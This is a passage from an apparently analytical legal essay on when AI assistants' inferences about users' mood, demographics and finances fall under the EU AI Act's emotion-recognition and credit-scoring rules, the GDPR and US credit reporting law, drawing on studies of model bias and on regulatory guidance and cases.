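In the same study, Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, tried to infer seven attributes from single PRISM chats. It did better than always guessing the most common group for only two of them, gender and English proficiency. GPT-4 did far better in the Reddit study by Staab and colleagues, but that study scored only attributes that human readers could infer, and an ordinary chat often contains much less evidence.

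Speech allows a cleaner test, because the words can stay the same while the speaker changes. Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Without Stereotyping*, tested eight models that take speech as input. Most recognised gender well and age less reliably. But when explicitly asked to adapt their answers to the speaker, most did so poorly unless they were also given the speaker's age or gender in writing. Stereotyped responses to women and older people persisted even when a transcript replaced the audio, so much of the bias can't have come from the voice.

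There is less evidence on mood and income. Sofroniew and colleagues tested the same question about an anniversary party while varying whether the user's marriage had been going well or badly. The "happy" vector was much more active before the reply when the marriage had been going well, but they did not measure the advice. The stereotyped chats in *Reading Between the Prompts* included cues to high and low socioeconomic status, but the clearest effects were for gender and race. These studies do not show how much an assistant's financial advice changes when only the hints about the user's income change.

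### What memory adds

Assistants with a memory feature save facts or summaries from earlier chats and add them to the model's input in later ones. A divorce mentioned in March can then affect an answer about mortgages in June. Memory also gives the model much more material for inferences. Kimi could infer little from a single PRISM chat, whereas the complete ChatGPT histories that Zaman and Garimella collected were often enough to reveal a user's country.

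A saved note also gives the model a stated fact instead of scattered hints. Choi and colleagues tested something similar while building their training data. They added one-line descriptions of a user, such as that the person exercises a few times a month, to the instructions a model receives before a chat, then asked questions where the fact should matter. Llama 3.1 70B's answers clearly reflected the description in about a quarter of some 420,000 pairings. Some of the automatically written questions may have been poor tests, but even an explicit note often has no visible effect on the answer.

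Notes can also make stereotyping worse. In the speech experiments by Ambilduke and colleagues, written labels for age and gender improved personalisation but also amplified stereotyped responses. If an assistant saves a wrong guess as a fact, every later conversation may start from the mistake. The user or the provider can inspect a saved note, whereas activations are normally discarded after the reply.

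### Can a system have the purpose of inferring?

Under the AI Act, a system's intended purpose depends on what the provider has written and advertised, so a probe result alone can't establish it. Sofroniew and colleagues explain that models would represent emotions even if nobody planned it, because they learn by predicting human writing, and a frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one. If decodable information were enough to create a purpose, almost every capable language model would have the purpose of inferring mood, gender, nationality and anything else someone had successfully trained a probe to detect, and intended purpose would no longer distinguish one product from another.

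A provider can truthfully say that its assistant is not meant to infer emotions even when the assistant's replies depend on a representation of the user's mood, so the statement is easily misunderstood. The provider can't easily stop the replies from depending on such representations either. When Neplenbroek and colleagues steered their models towards "no information" about the user, answers to indirect questions generally mentioned the stereotyped group more often.

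One could reasonably argue, however, that companies do intend their assistants to infer emotion. They train assistants to be considerate, and an assistant can hardly console someone without registering in some way that they are sad. Someone who wants a result usually also intends the steps they know it requires. This argument is strong when a provider advertises an assistant that understands how its users feel, but weaker for general competence with language. Few people would call translation software an emotion detector, even though it has to register that a letter is angry to translate it well.

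The purpose test works better for features that someone chose to build, such as a memory that sorts users by income. But it could treat a chat model more strictly when a dashboard lets users see and correct what the model has inferred. The Harvard dashboard plainly had the purpose of inferring socioeconomic status, because it displayed the inference to the user. The same chat model without the dashboard had no such purpose, even though its answers could depend on the same representation.

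## When is reading a user's mood emotion recognition in law?

A dashboard that displays a user's mood has an obvious purpose, but the type of data also matters under the AI Act. Article 3(39) defines an emotion recognition system as one "for the purpose of identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" of people "on the basis of their biometric data". An assistant that infers despair from a typed message is therefore outside the definition, even if its provider advertises that ability, though one that infers it from a shaking voice may be covered.

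### Emotions, intentions and biometric data

Recital 18 of the AI Act names happiness, sadness, anger, shame and several other emotions, and excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. The European Commission's 2025 *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* treat the list as illustrative. They also count detecting an "angry attitude", so a company can't avoid the rules by choosing another word. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, objects that nobody has distinguished emotion from mood, which makes it unclear whether the workplace ban covers mood detection. The Commission has since partly answered this in its 2026 draft high-risk guidelines, which count a watch that monitors its wearer's mood as emotion recognition.

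It is harder to say whether detecting illness counts as emotion recognition. The European Commission states that identifying whether someone is sick does not, but also that a system for detecting burnout or depression among staff is still illegal. The Commission may assume that such a system works by inferring emotions, but it doesn't explain. Software that infers disease from the way a patient walks is high-risk in any case, because the Commission classes it as biometric categorisation under a neighbouring entry in Annex III, point 1(b).

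The definition also covers intentions, whereas the ban on emotion inference at work and in education mentions only emotions. As an example of inferring intentions, the Future of Privacy Forum describes software that watches an employee's face on video calls for signs that they mean to resign. The Commission and the Dutch data protection authority both read the ban as covering intentions too. A chatbot has to work out what its user wants in every exchange, but the requirement of biometric data excludes ordinary chatbots because they usually learn this from the user's words.

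Article 3(34) of the EU AI Act defines biometric data as personal data that results from specific technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The European Commission includes faces, voices, gait, eye movements, heartbeats, brain signals and typing rhythm, but excludes the content of written text. Inferring a user's mood only from the text of their messages is therefore not emotion recognition under the Act, though inferring it from the way they type can be.

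EU data protection law defines biometric data more narrowly than the AI Act does, requiring that the data also allow or confirm the person's unique identification. The Future of Privacy Forum argues that the Commission overlooked recital 14 of the AI Act, under which the Act's term should be read in the light of the data protection one. On the narrower definition, the emotion rules would not cover many emotion recognition systems, because a program can detect that a caller is angry without being able to identify the caller. The Commission's reading seems better, since the narrower definition would leave the rules with little to regulate, but only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle the question.

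How a voice assistant processes speech may also matter. Some assistants convert speech to text and pass only the text to a language model. Any mood the model infers then comes from the words, so the inference is probably outside the definition. Other models take in the audio directly and can use pitch, pauses and sighs. Users may have no way of knowing which kind of assistant they are speaking to.

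### A ban, a heavy class and a notice

A company that breaks Article 5(1)(f), the ban on inferring emotions at work and in education, risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's guidelines limit the ban to emotions inferred from biometric data, although the ban's wording doesn't mention such data. The Commission adds this limit for consistency with the Act's other rules on emotion recognition, and also argues that every ban should be interpreted narrowly because of the size of the fines. Read literally, the ban would make it illegal to use software that infers employees' moods from their emails. The guidelines don't bind the courts, so an employer that relies on them takes some risk.

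The Commission interprets "workplace" much more broadly. The term covers contractors, trainees, volunteers and job applicants, in any physical or virtual place where people work. Software that tracks the emotional tone of video meetings is illegal even if its aim is to prevent conflict. A call centre may monitor its customers' voices for anger, but it may monitor its employees' voices only in training exercises whose results are never shared with the people who decide on promotion. Someone studying alone may use a language-learning app that reads emotions, but a school may not require its pupils to use one.

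The exceptions for medical and safety reasons are narrow. The European Commission expects therapeutic uses to involve a certified medical device, and it also accepts emotion recognition that helps autistic, blind or deaf people at work. General monitoring of stress or well-being doesn't qualify. The safety exception covers only protecting life and health, so an employer might measure the stress of someone operating dangerous machinery but may not use emotion recognition to prevent theft. The employer also may not reuse the stress data to judge the person's performance.

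Elsewhere, emotion recognition is legal but high-risk under point 1(c) of Annex III. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), this applies to every emotion recognition system that the Act does not ban. That statement rules out the Article 6(3) exemption, though few emotion recognition systems would qualify for it, because they will often involve profiling. Systems for private use are high-risk too. If a company sells a device that helps autistic people read others' emotions at home, it has all the duties of a provider of a high-risk system, even though its customers have no duties under the Act.

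Under Article 50(3), the deployer must tell people that the system is operating, at the latest when they are first exposed to it, but need not say why. The duty also covers recordings that the deployer analyses later. This duty already applies, while the high-risk duties start only in December 2027. Until then, this notice is the Act's main specific requirement for emotion recognition outside work and education.

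A person who uses an assistant at home is not a deployer and so doesn't have the duty to give notice, but the company that runs the assistant might. One of the European Commission's examples of a proper notice is a pop-up, shown before a computer game starts, telling players that the game records their faces and captures their emotions. The player may well be at home, so the example makes sense only if someone else, presumably the game company, can be the deployer. The same reasoning could apply to a company that runs a voice assistant on its own servers, although the Commission doesn't say so. It discusses voice assistants and AI companions under a different rule, Article 50(1), which requires providers to make clear that the user is dealing with a machine.

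### Watches, call centres and companions

Paragraphs 171 to 177 of the draft high-risk guidelines explain point 1(c), and the European Commission follows them with examples, including these:

| System | What it measures | Emotion recognition? |
|---|---|---|
| Call-centre software that routes angry customers to a person | Vocal tone, pitch and volume | Yes |
| Watch that monitors its wearer's mood | Signals such as voice and heart rate | Yes, even if only the wearer sees the result |
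| Game that measures players' reactions | Posture, face, eye closure and gaze | Yes |
| Concert cameras that look for aggression | Voices, faces and movements | Yes, because they screen individuals |
| Car that detects a drowsy driver | Posture, face, eye closure and gaze | No, because fatigue is a physical state |
| Counter of a newsreader's smiles | Face | No, because it only records an expression |

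The game and the car measure the same things, so only their purpose makes one high-risk and leaves the other outside the entry. This distinction works for a company that sells either a game or a car, but it helps much less with a general model that accepts video and could do both jobs.

The smile counter would become an emotion recognition system if its operator used the smiles to conclude that the newsreader was happy. General-purpose models easily go from describing an expression to inferring an emotion. Someone who asks an assistant to describe a wedding photograph will probably read that the couple look happy, and few people would think of that as emotion recognition.

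Paragraph 173 deals with companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or comfort. The European Commission writes that the Act does not specifically classify language-based companions as high-risk, but that a companion may be high-risk if its provider intends it to recognise emotions from biometric data such as voice or video calls. The paragraph cites point 1(b), on biometric categorisation, but the Commission seems to have meant 1(c). The slip changes little because both entries lead to the high-risk class, but their conditions differ and a final version should correct it. The law firm Slaughter and May reported in *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published* that feedback was due by 23 June 2026 and that adoption had no formal timeline.

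A companion that tracks a lonely person's feelings through months of typed conversation is therefore outside point 1(c), even if it is sold for that purpose. On artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website run by the Future of Life Institute, a guide to AI used for emotional support discusses only medical device law as a route to high-risk status. The guide also cites Article 5(1)(b), which does cover text. It bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability in ways likely to cause significant harm, and it applies to a system's effect as well as its objective.

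### Voice assistants that adapt to tone

In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission accepts that the provider of a general-purpose system able to recognise emotions may not know where customers will use it, or whether a medical or safety exception applies. The provider may exclude banned uses in its terms and instructions. It need not monitor all its customers for violations, but it must act if it learns that one is breaking the ban.

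The main text of the same guidelines lists "AI system to infer emotions" as a condition of the ban, but a footnote adds that when a provider places a product on the market, it may be enough for the technology to be "capable of inferring emotions". Taken literally, this would replace purpose with capability as the test and could make it illegal to sell any good voice model to an employer. That reading is hard to reconcile with the main text, which describes how providers can sell such models lawfully.

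Some providers have made their purpose much easier to establish. When OpenAI began releasing ChatGPT's advanced voice mode in July 2024, it said the feature senses and responds to users' emotions. Google's developer documentation describes an "affective dialog" option that adapts a model's replies to the speaker's expression and tone. Hume AI, which specialises in this area, sells what it calls an empathic voice interface.

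If a provider advertises that its voice assistant senses emotions, there is a strong case that it sells an emotion recognition system. Promotional statements are evidence of intended purpose under Article 3(12), and a voice can supply biometric data. The case remains strong even if the provider says that the product is for conversation and senses emotions only to improve it, because a listed use does not have to be a system's only purpose. The watch in the draft guidelines also reads moods for a further purpose, to offer its wearer suggestions.

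The claim that an assistant "adapts to your tone" is more ambiguous. Under recital 18, a raised voice or a whisper is a readily apparent expression, and merely detecting it is not emotion recognition. An assistant that whispers back to a user who whispers has not inferred the user's feelings, but one that speaks gently because the user sounds upset has inferred them, at least if its provider designed it to do so. If a model learned both behaviours from recordings of human conversation, its provider may be unable to tell which is occurring.

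The provider could also delete the claim from its advertising. That would remove the best evidence that the model was intended to infer emotions, without changing what the model can detect in the user's voice.

### How well do the systems work?

Much of the case for strict rules rests on doubt that emotion recognition works. Recital 44 of the Act mentions serious concerns about the technology's scientific basis and lists limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability as shortcomings. The European Commission points to a 2019 review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, which uses the same three terms about inferring emotion from faces.

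- Limited reliability means that people who feel the same emotion don't consistently make the same face. An angry person may scowl, cry, laugh or show nothing.
- Lack of specificity means that the same face accompanies different emotions and other states. People also scowl when they concentrate.
- Limited generalisability means that findings from one culture or setting may not hold in another.

Other psychologists think the review understates how much faces convey. In *Sixteen Facial Expressions Occur in Similar Contexts Worldwide* (2021), Cowen, Keltner and colleagues used a neural network to analyse 6 million videos from 144 countries. Each of 16 kinds of expression tended to appear in particular contexts, and about 70% of these associations held across 12 regions. This is good evidence that expressions are not arbitrary, but the study linked faces to situations such as weddings and sporting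 events and did not measure what anyone felt. Even a real pattern across millions of videos may also be of little use for judging one employee on one video call. Alan Cowen, the lead author, later founded Hume AI.

General models' scores on emotion tests need similar care. In Alibaba's *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025), a small open model that accepts speech, images and video has an accuracy of 57% on MELD, a test of sorting lines from the sitcom *Friends* into seven emotion categories. "Neutral" is the correct answer for about 48% of the test lines, so a program that always gave that answer would score only nine points lower. The leading assistants of late 2026 are far more capable in general, but even a better score on MELD would not show that a model can tell what people feel, because the labels record what viewers thought the actors were expressing, not emotions the actors felt.

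General models can combine tone of voice with the words and the earlier conversation, which gives them an advantage over the face-reading software that prompted much of the criticism. Barrett and colleagues found that the face alone lacks this context. A sigh is easier to interpret when the person has just mentioned an eviction notice. In such a case, the model may be inferring the emotion mostly from the words, which the legal definition leaves out.

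### The same distress in three settings

A user who tells an assistant about missing work might add that they can't face going in on Monday. The assistant might reply gently and suggest talking to someone they trust.

Reading a user's mood from a message typed to a consumer assistant is not emotion recognition in law, because the assistant has only text. It would become so only if the provider also used something like typing rhythm to judge the user's mood. According to the guide on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission's transparency guidelines suggest that the provider may need to remind a user in distress more than once that the assistant is a machine. To do that, the provider would need some way of noticing the distress.

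If the user spoke the same words to a consumer assistant, the answer would depend on the product. An assistant that works from a transcript is probably in the same position as the typed one. An assistant that processes the sound of the voice meets the biometric condition, at least on the Commission's reading, and its status then depends on its purpose. If the provider describes it as an everyday helper, the inference behind the gentle reply is incidental and point 1(c) probably does not apply. If the provider advertises that it senses emotions, the high-risk duties will apply once they take effect, unless the exemption for products already on sale covers it. The duty to inform applies now if the provider is also a deployer.

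The ban is relevant if the user spoke to an assistant supplied by their employer. An employer that asks the assistant for a weekly report on how stressed its staff sound is plainly breaking it. The case is harder if the employer asks for no information about mood, and the assistant only softens its reply and stores no record of the user's mood. The employer can then argue that it isn't using the system to infer emotions.

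The European Commission offers some support for this argument. Cameras used to detect aggression in a football crowd will inevitably also read the faces of security staff. The Commission says the ban does not cover these cameras because assessing employees is not their primary objective. But the cameras are aimed at other people, and deployers must still try to avoid screening employees. In a conversation with an office assistant, the employee is the only person whose emotions the assistant could infer. The Future of Privacy Forum considers it unclear whether the ban covers secondary functions at all, citing a meeting transcription tool that can also infer emotions.

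An employer would therefore be unwise to rely on the argument if the provider advertises sensitivity to emotion. The medical exception wouldn't help, since the Commission excludes general concern for employees' well-being from it. Turning the feature off or choosing an assistant that works from transcripts would be safer.

### Does the biometric line follow the harm?

There are good reasons to treat voices and faces differently from text. People can choose their words more easily than they can control a tremor or a blush. Cameras and microphones also pick up passers-by who never chose to use the system, whereas a typed message reaches an assistant because someone sent it. The doubts in recital 44 also apply more strongly to expressions than to words, since someone who writes "I'm furious" leaves little uncertainty about their mood.

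A rule without the biometric limit would also cover much ordinary software. Programs that sort customers' emails by how annoyed they sound would be high-risk. Any chatbot designed to work out what its user wants might be high-risk too, because the definition includes intentions.

But words can reveal at least as much as a voice. In the simulated chats that Wang and colleagues studied, a model could often identify the user's mental health conditions from text alone. People may also tell an assistant things they would never show on their faces. The Act's emotion rules therefore exempt text, even though it is more reliable and more revealing than the faces and voices they cover. This makes some sense if the aim is to stop companies from misjudging people, but it doesn't protect someone who wanted to keep their feelings private and whose feelings a company has read correctly.

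The mismatch between the ban's purpose and its scope is worst at work. Article 5(1)(f) exists because employees and students are in a weak position and can't easily refuse monitoring. An employer that searches its staff's typed conversations with an AI office assistant for signs of low morale takes advantage of the same weakness, and probably learns more than it would from their voices. The Commission reads the article as allowing this.

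Data protection law may still stop a system from reading a user's mood. In a 2022 case described by the Future of Privacy Forum, the Hungarian data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken the law by using AI to analyse the emotions of customers and employees in recorded calls, and ordered it to stop. The authority treated the recordings as ordinary personal data and did not need to classify them as biometric. The same reasoning could extend to typed messages, which are also personal data. But the authority would have to weigh the interests on each side in every case, whereas under a ban employees know in advance that the practice is illegal.

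Limiting emotion recognition to biometric data is easiest to defend in shops, stations and stadiums, where the main worry is covert observation. In workplaces and schools, the literal wording of Article 5(1)(f) fits the reason for the ban better than the Commission's narrower reading. A court that adopted the literal reading would have to decide whether the ban covers an office assistant that replies kindly to an unhappy message. It could distinguish an employer that sets out to learn how its staff feel from one whose software merely responds to what they write.

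## When does an assistant's view of someone's finances become credit scoring?

Point 5(b) of Annex III to the AI Act covers AI systems intended to evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, except those used to detect financial fraud. It does not require biometric data, so a system that uses a typed message or an uploaded bank statement can fall within it. An assistant that reads a bank statement and calls a loan unwise has made a similar judgement. Whether the Act applies depends on what the provider intends the system to do, while under European data protection law and American credit reporting law it also matters who relies on the judgement.

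### Numbers, rankings and labels

The Act defines neither creditworthiness nor a credit score, but the European Commission's draft high-risk guidelines describe both. Evaluating creditworthiness means assessing a person's ability and willingness to pay for credit or services. A credit score is a representation of that creditworthiness and may be a number, a ranking or a label, so a system that sorts applicants into "safe" and "doubtful" produces scores. Labels matter for language models, which usually answer in words. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) summarises a score as a "quantified" representation, which is narrower than the draft.

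Point 5(b) covers systems intended to evaluate people's creditworthiness or to establish their credit score, so a provider can't avoid it by leaving out the score. The evaluation may use income and payment history, or demographic data such as age, education and place of residence. A general model can infer some of this information from ordinary text.

Having a person make the final decision, such as a bank employee who signs off every loan, doesn't change the classification. The Commission reasons that human involvement cannot change what a system is for, and the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems anyway.

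Point 5(b) protects only natural persons. Sole traders are natural persons, yet one of the Commission's examples excludes a system that scores the owner of an unincorporated business using only business data. That distinction will be hard to apply to a freelancer who uses one bank account for both client payments and groceries.

### Mortgages, rent and holidays

The Commission also limits point 5(b) to essential services, a condition from the heading of point 5 and its recital. These include housing, electricity, telecommunications, bank accounts, mortgages and ordinary loans. The draft excludes share purchases, margin trading, premium credit cards and special loans such as holiday loans.

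Limiting the high-risk category to essential services is reasonable, because a person refused a holiday loan loses much less than one refused a flat. But software that assesses whether someone can repay a holiday loan could also assess whether they can pay rent. The Commission therefore requires the provider to show the supervisory authority that its system is intended solely for non-essential services. A system intended for both essential and non-essential services is high-risk.

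A company that supplies only travel lenders can probably meet this burden. The provider of a general assistant could hardly meet it if it advertised help with judging borrowers, because its customers could ask about any kind of loan. If the provider doesn't offer to judge borrowers, the question of which loans are essential may never arise.

If a system has several purposes and one of them is credit scoring, the Commission would limit the compliance assessment to credit scoring. A provider that added a credit-scoring feature to an assistant would not have to show that the assistant's other functions, such as writing poetry, met the high-risk requirements.

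### Where credit and insurance differ

Point 5(c) covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. The Commission treats pricing and fraud detection differently under the two entries:

| Function | Credit, point 5(b) | Life and health insurance, point 5(c) |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the person | Covered | Covered |
| Setting the price only | Not covered, even if it uses a credit score | Covered |
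| Detecting fraud | Not covered if this is the main intended use | Not covered only if it is a separate system |
| Work after the contract begins | Monitoring existing loans is not covered | Managing claims is not covered |

The Commission's draft treats loan pricing differently from insurance pricing because the Act mentions pricing only for insurance. The distinction is awkward in practice because a high enough interest rate can make a loan unaffordable. The draft narrows the gap by covering any system that evaluates borrowers and sets their rates in one integrated process. An assistant that reads a statement and proposes an interest rate in the same reply would probably fit that description, if its provider intended it for lenders. Splitting the work between several AI agents wouldn't change this, because the draft treats components that jointly influence a decision as one system.

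The fraud exception covers tools that spot forged payslips or suspicious patterns in applications, even if a lender later uses their output to assess creditworthiness. The Commission requires fraud detection to be the main intended use, although elsewhere in the draft it says a system's main purpose is irrelevant to classification. The two statements are compatible if the main purpose matters only for claiming the exception. A provider still couldn't exempt a credit-scoring system by adding a fraud check.

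The Commission reads "risk assessment and pricing" in the insurance entry as covering a system that does either. The entry includes private long-term care insurance, some personal pensions and the life insurance that pays off a borrower's mortgage, but not car or home insurance.

Claims management is the most questionable omission. A system that guesses an applicant has diabetes is high-risk if the insurer uses the guess to set a premium, but point 5(c) does not apply if the insurer uses a similar guess to decide how much of a hospital bill to pay. The Commission concedes that claims decisions can affect the enjoyment of insurance, and they may matter more to a sick person than the premium did.

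### Advice for the applicant

One of the Commission's examples of a system outside point 5(b) is a support tool that helps people complete a credit application and may provide "dynamic feedback on how specific answers may influence the likelihood of approval". This is close to what a general assistant does. The Commission excludes the tool because it takes no part in the lender's formal assessment.

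To give such feedback, the tool has to predict how a lender would judge the applicant, which is very close to evaluating creditworthiness. The prediction is classed as high-risk if a lender uses it to decide on an application, but not if the applicant uses it to prepare one. This distinction makes sense because applicants can ignore the advice, and heavy duties might discourage companies from offering help that people need. However, someone who receives a wrongly pessimistic forecast may never apply, so there would be no lender's decision for them to challenge.

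The draft also excludes systems that classify customers for personalised marketing, provided the classification is not used in assessing creditworthiness. An assistant could therefore infer that a user is short of money and show them advertisements for expensive loans without counting as a credit-scoring system under point 5(b).

These readings could still change. The Commission extended its consultation to 23 July 2026 and planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance software company Secure Privacy.

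### A score that was already a decision

EU data protection law can apply to a credit score because of how lenders use it. Article 22(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders scores that predict whether people will repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA about it, the agency told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

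In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that producing the score could itself be a decision under Article 22. It reasoned as follows:

1. The word "decision" is broad enough to include the result of calculating how likely someone is to repay.
2. The calculation was automated profiling.
3. It significantly affected the person, because banks drew strongly on the score and refused a loan in almost all cases where it was too low.

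The Court also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's action counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain its scoring, and the bank generally could not explain it because it didn't know how the agency had reached the score.

Such scoring is therefore forbidden unless it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. The person also has a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. Where the scoring rests on a contract or consent, they can demand human intervention and contest the result.

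An analysis on the legal scholarship site Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling depends on a factual finding about how banks used the score. The same score might count as a decision when one lender follows it automatically, but as only one piece of evidence when another weighs it against an interview. Under this approach, unlike under the AI Act's purpose test, a provider can't know before selling a system how it will be classified.

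The ruling applies only loosely to general assistants. SCHUFA held its own data about people, and its business was supplying scores to lenders. An assistant's provider might do no more than process a statement that a user pasted in. That user is then probably the controller, the party that decides why and how to use the data and owes most of the GDPR's duties. A landlord in that position may be even less able than a bank to explain the result. The provider may not be able to explain it either, because a language model's explanation of a result does not always match how the model produced it.

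### Disclaimers in American law

The 1970 US Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) regulates "consumer reports", which contain information bearing on matters such as a person's creditworthiness, character or reputation. The information must also be "used or expected to be used", or collected, as a factor in deciding the person's eligibility for credit, insurance, employment or certain other things. The definition therefore covers actual as well as intended use.

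But the information must come from a consumer reporting agency, a company that assembles or evaluates information about people in order to provide such reports to others. So there is still a purpose test, which applies to the company's activity. Agencies must take reasonable steps to ensure accuracy and to check that their customers have a lawful reason to see a report. A business that refuses someone because of a report must tell them so.

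The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) applied the Fair Credit Reporting Act to online profiles in a 2012 case against Spokeo, a data broker. Spokeo's profiles could include a person's hobbies, ethnicity, religion and photographs. According to the FTC, Spokeo marketed the profiles to recruiters from 2008 to 2010 and built a section of its website for recruiters. Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle.

Filiquarian sold 99-cent apps for searching criminal records. It stated in disclaimers that the results were not for screening people for jobs, insurance or credit, but it advertised the apps to people who were hiring. The FTC alleged that the disclaimers were not enough, because the company advertised and expected the use it had disclaimed. Filiquarian settled in 2013.

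Both cases ended in settlements without an admission, so no court ruled on whether disclaimers work, and the FTC's announcement about Spokeo doesn't mention one. Lawyers sometimes overstate the cases by citing them together as proof that disclaimers don't work. The consumer group PIRG did complain, in *Spokeo to pay $800,000 in FTC settlement*, that Spokeo had changed its disclosures and still appeared to sell profiles. The law firm Hogan Lovells concluded in *FTC Fines Data Broker $800,000 for Marketing Consumer Profiles to Employers* that the agency would find it harder to prove a case without evidence of marketing to employers.

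The FTC had taken a broader position in 2012, when it sent warning letters to the developers of six apps. It told them that they had to comply if they had reason to believe customers were using their reports for employment or other regulated purposes, regardless of their disclaimers. Under that approach, a company could take on duties because of what it learned from complaints or its own records, even if it had never advertised the use. Such knowledge would not by itself change a system's intended purpose under the AI Act.

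### The Eightfold case

A lawsuit filed in January 2026 tests whether the FCRA applies to AI software that scores people for someone else. In *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, two job applicants are suing Eightfold, whose software helps employers assess candidates. They allege that Eightfold secretly produced dossiers and scored each applicant's likelihood of success from 0 to 5, according to *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports*, by the law firm Epstein Becker Green. *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (Akin Gump, 2026) adds that the software labelled applicants with terms such as "team player" and "introvert".

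The plaintiffs' argument in this employment case depends on a comparison with credit. According to Fortune (2026), they argue that people should be able to find out why an AI tool gave them a low score, for the same reason they can find out why a credit agency did. The applicants need to prove only that Eightfold supplied consumer reports without following the rules, not that the scores were discriminatory or wrong.

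Eightfold replies that it is a software company. In April it argued that the FCRA does not apply to software that analyses, for an employer's internal use, information people have provided, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). In its July brief, the company denied compiling dossiers from outside sources or selling reports, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026). Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* reports that Eightfold had already told the press it does not scrape social media.

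The case had moved to a federal court in California by April, and *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) still described the question as undecided on 1 October. If the court accepts Eightfold's argument, providers of general assistants will have an even easier defence, because they are further from the business of reporting on people. If it rejects the argument, the consequences for assistants will depend largely on its reasons. A ruling based on outside data would have little bearing on an assistant that reads only what a customer pastes in, but it could matter for one that searches the web for an applicant's name and returns a profile.

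Plaintiffs can also sue under discrimination law, whether or not a score is a consumer report. In June 2026, a federal judge allowed most of the claims in *Mobley v. Workday* to proceed, Mills reports. The suit alleges that Workday's applicant screening disadvantages people because of their race, age or disability.

### Language models as lenders

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2024) tested general-purpose models on lending decisions. They varied the applicant's race and credit score in real mortgage applications and asked models from three leading companies whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate.

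The models recommended rejecting Black applicants more often and charging them higher interest rates than otherwise identical white applicants. The gaps were widest for applicants with low credit scores and for riskier loans. A Black applicant needed a credit score about 120 points higher than a white applicant's to have the same chance of approval. Telling the models to avoid bias eliminated the approval gap and reduced the interest rate gap, but a landlord who pastes in a bank statement is unlikely to add that instruction.

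These models are now several generations old, so the size of the gaps is a poor guide to current assistants. The experiment also stated each applicant's race, whereas an assistant reading a bank statement might only be able to guess it from a name or a shop. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues compared newer models' advice after real chats and found only small differences in recommended salary between demographic groups. That is mildly reassuring, but recommending a salary is a different task from refusing a loan.

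Bowen and colleagues also found that the models' recommendations correlated strongly with real lenders' decisions, although the models had no special training. This shows that the models can imitate lenders, including any unfair habits lenders have, but not that they can predict who will repay. Developers fit a conventional credit score to records of past borrowers and can check it against later defaults. If it gives 1,000 people a 5% chance of default, about 50 of them should default. Nobody can check an assistant's description of an applicant as "fairly reliable" in this way.

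German law had a similar requirement for scoring at the time of the SCHUFA case. According to the CJEU, the data used to produce a score had to be demonstrably relevant under a "scientifically recognised mathematical statistical method". A language model's opinion of a bank statement would be unlikely to meet that standard, even if it sounded sensible.

### Who owes what for one bank statement

Suppose first that the user uploads their own bank statement and asks whether they can afford a loan. Point 5(b) probably does not apply, because the provider of an everyday assistant doesn't intend it to score borrowers and the Commission excludes even dedicated tools that help applicants. Article 22 of the GDPR is unlikely to apply either, since only the user acts on the answer. Under the FCRA, nobody has supplied a report to a third party. The provider still has ordinary data protection duties,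 which can be demanding because a bank statement may show payments to a clinic, a church or a trade union.

If the assistant passes its opinion to a partner lender that uses it to decide on applications, however, the provider has built a feature that supplies credit scores to a third party, which the Commission gives as an example of a high-risk use. The SCHUFA ruling would apply if the lender drew strongly on the opinion. In the United States, the provider would struggle to deny that it expected the lender to use the opinion to decide eligibility for credit.

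A landlord might paste in the same statement and ask whether the applicant will pay the rent. Answering that question evaluates creditworthiness for an essential service. If the provider advertises the assistant for screening tenants, the provider must meet the high-risk duties once they apply, and a professional landlord has the lighter duties of a deployer. If the provider advertises only everyday help, the landlord may have changed the system's purpose and become its provider, though it is doubtful that pasting in one statement is enough.

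The landlord's data protection duties are clearer. The landlord needs a lawful basis for using the statement and must tell the applicant how they use it. If they reject everyone the assistant advises against, they risk making the automated decisions that Article 22 restricts. In the United States, a statement that comes straight from the applicant is not a consumer report, because no reporting agency supplied it. A landlord who refuses the applicant because of a conventional credit report must give notice under the FCRA. Refusing because of the assistant's opinion would require notice only if the assistant's provider counted as a reporting agency.

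The bank has the heaviest duties when a loan officer asks the same question every day. If the bank has adopted this practice, it takes on a provider's duties because it has changed the assistant's purpose. As the deployer, it must also assess the assistant's impact on fundamental rights before using it and tell applicants that it is in use. If the officer was breaking the bank's rules, it would be harder to argue that the bank had changed the assistant's purpose, but the bank would still be responsible for its customers' data.

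What the officer can ask for also matters. In its examples about public benefits, the European Commission exempts a chatbot that only gives a case handler existing facts, such as an applicant's age, but not one that tailors legal answers to the applicant's eligibility. By analogy, a bank's assistant would not be high-risk if it were set up only to add up six months of salary payments. The exemption no longer fits if the officer can also ask whether the applicant is likely to repay, and the same chat window will usually accept both requests.

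## When does a chatbot that discusses symptoms become a medical device?

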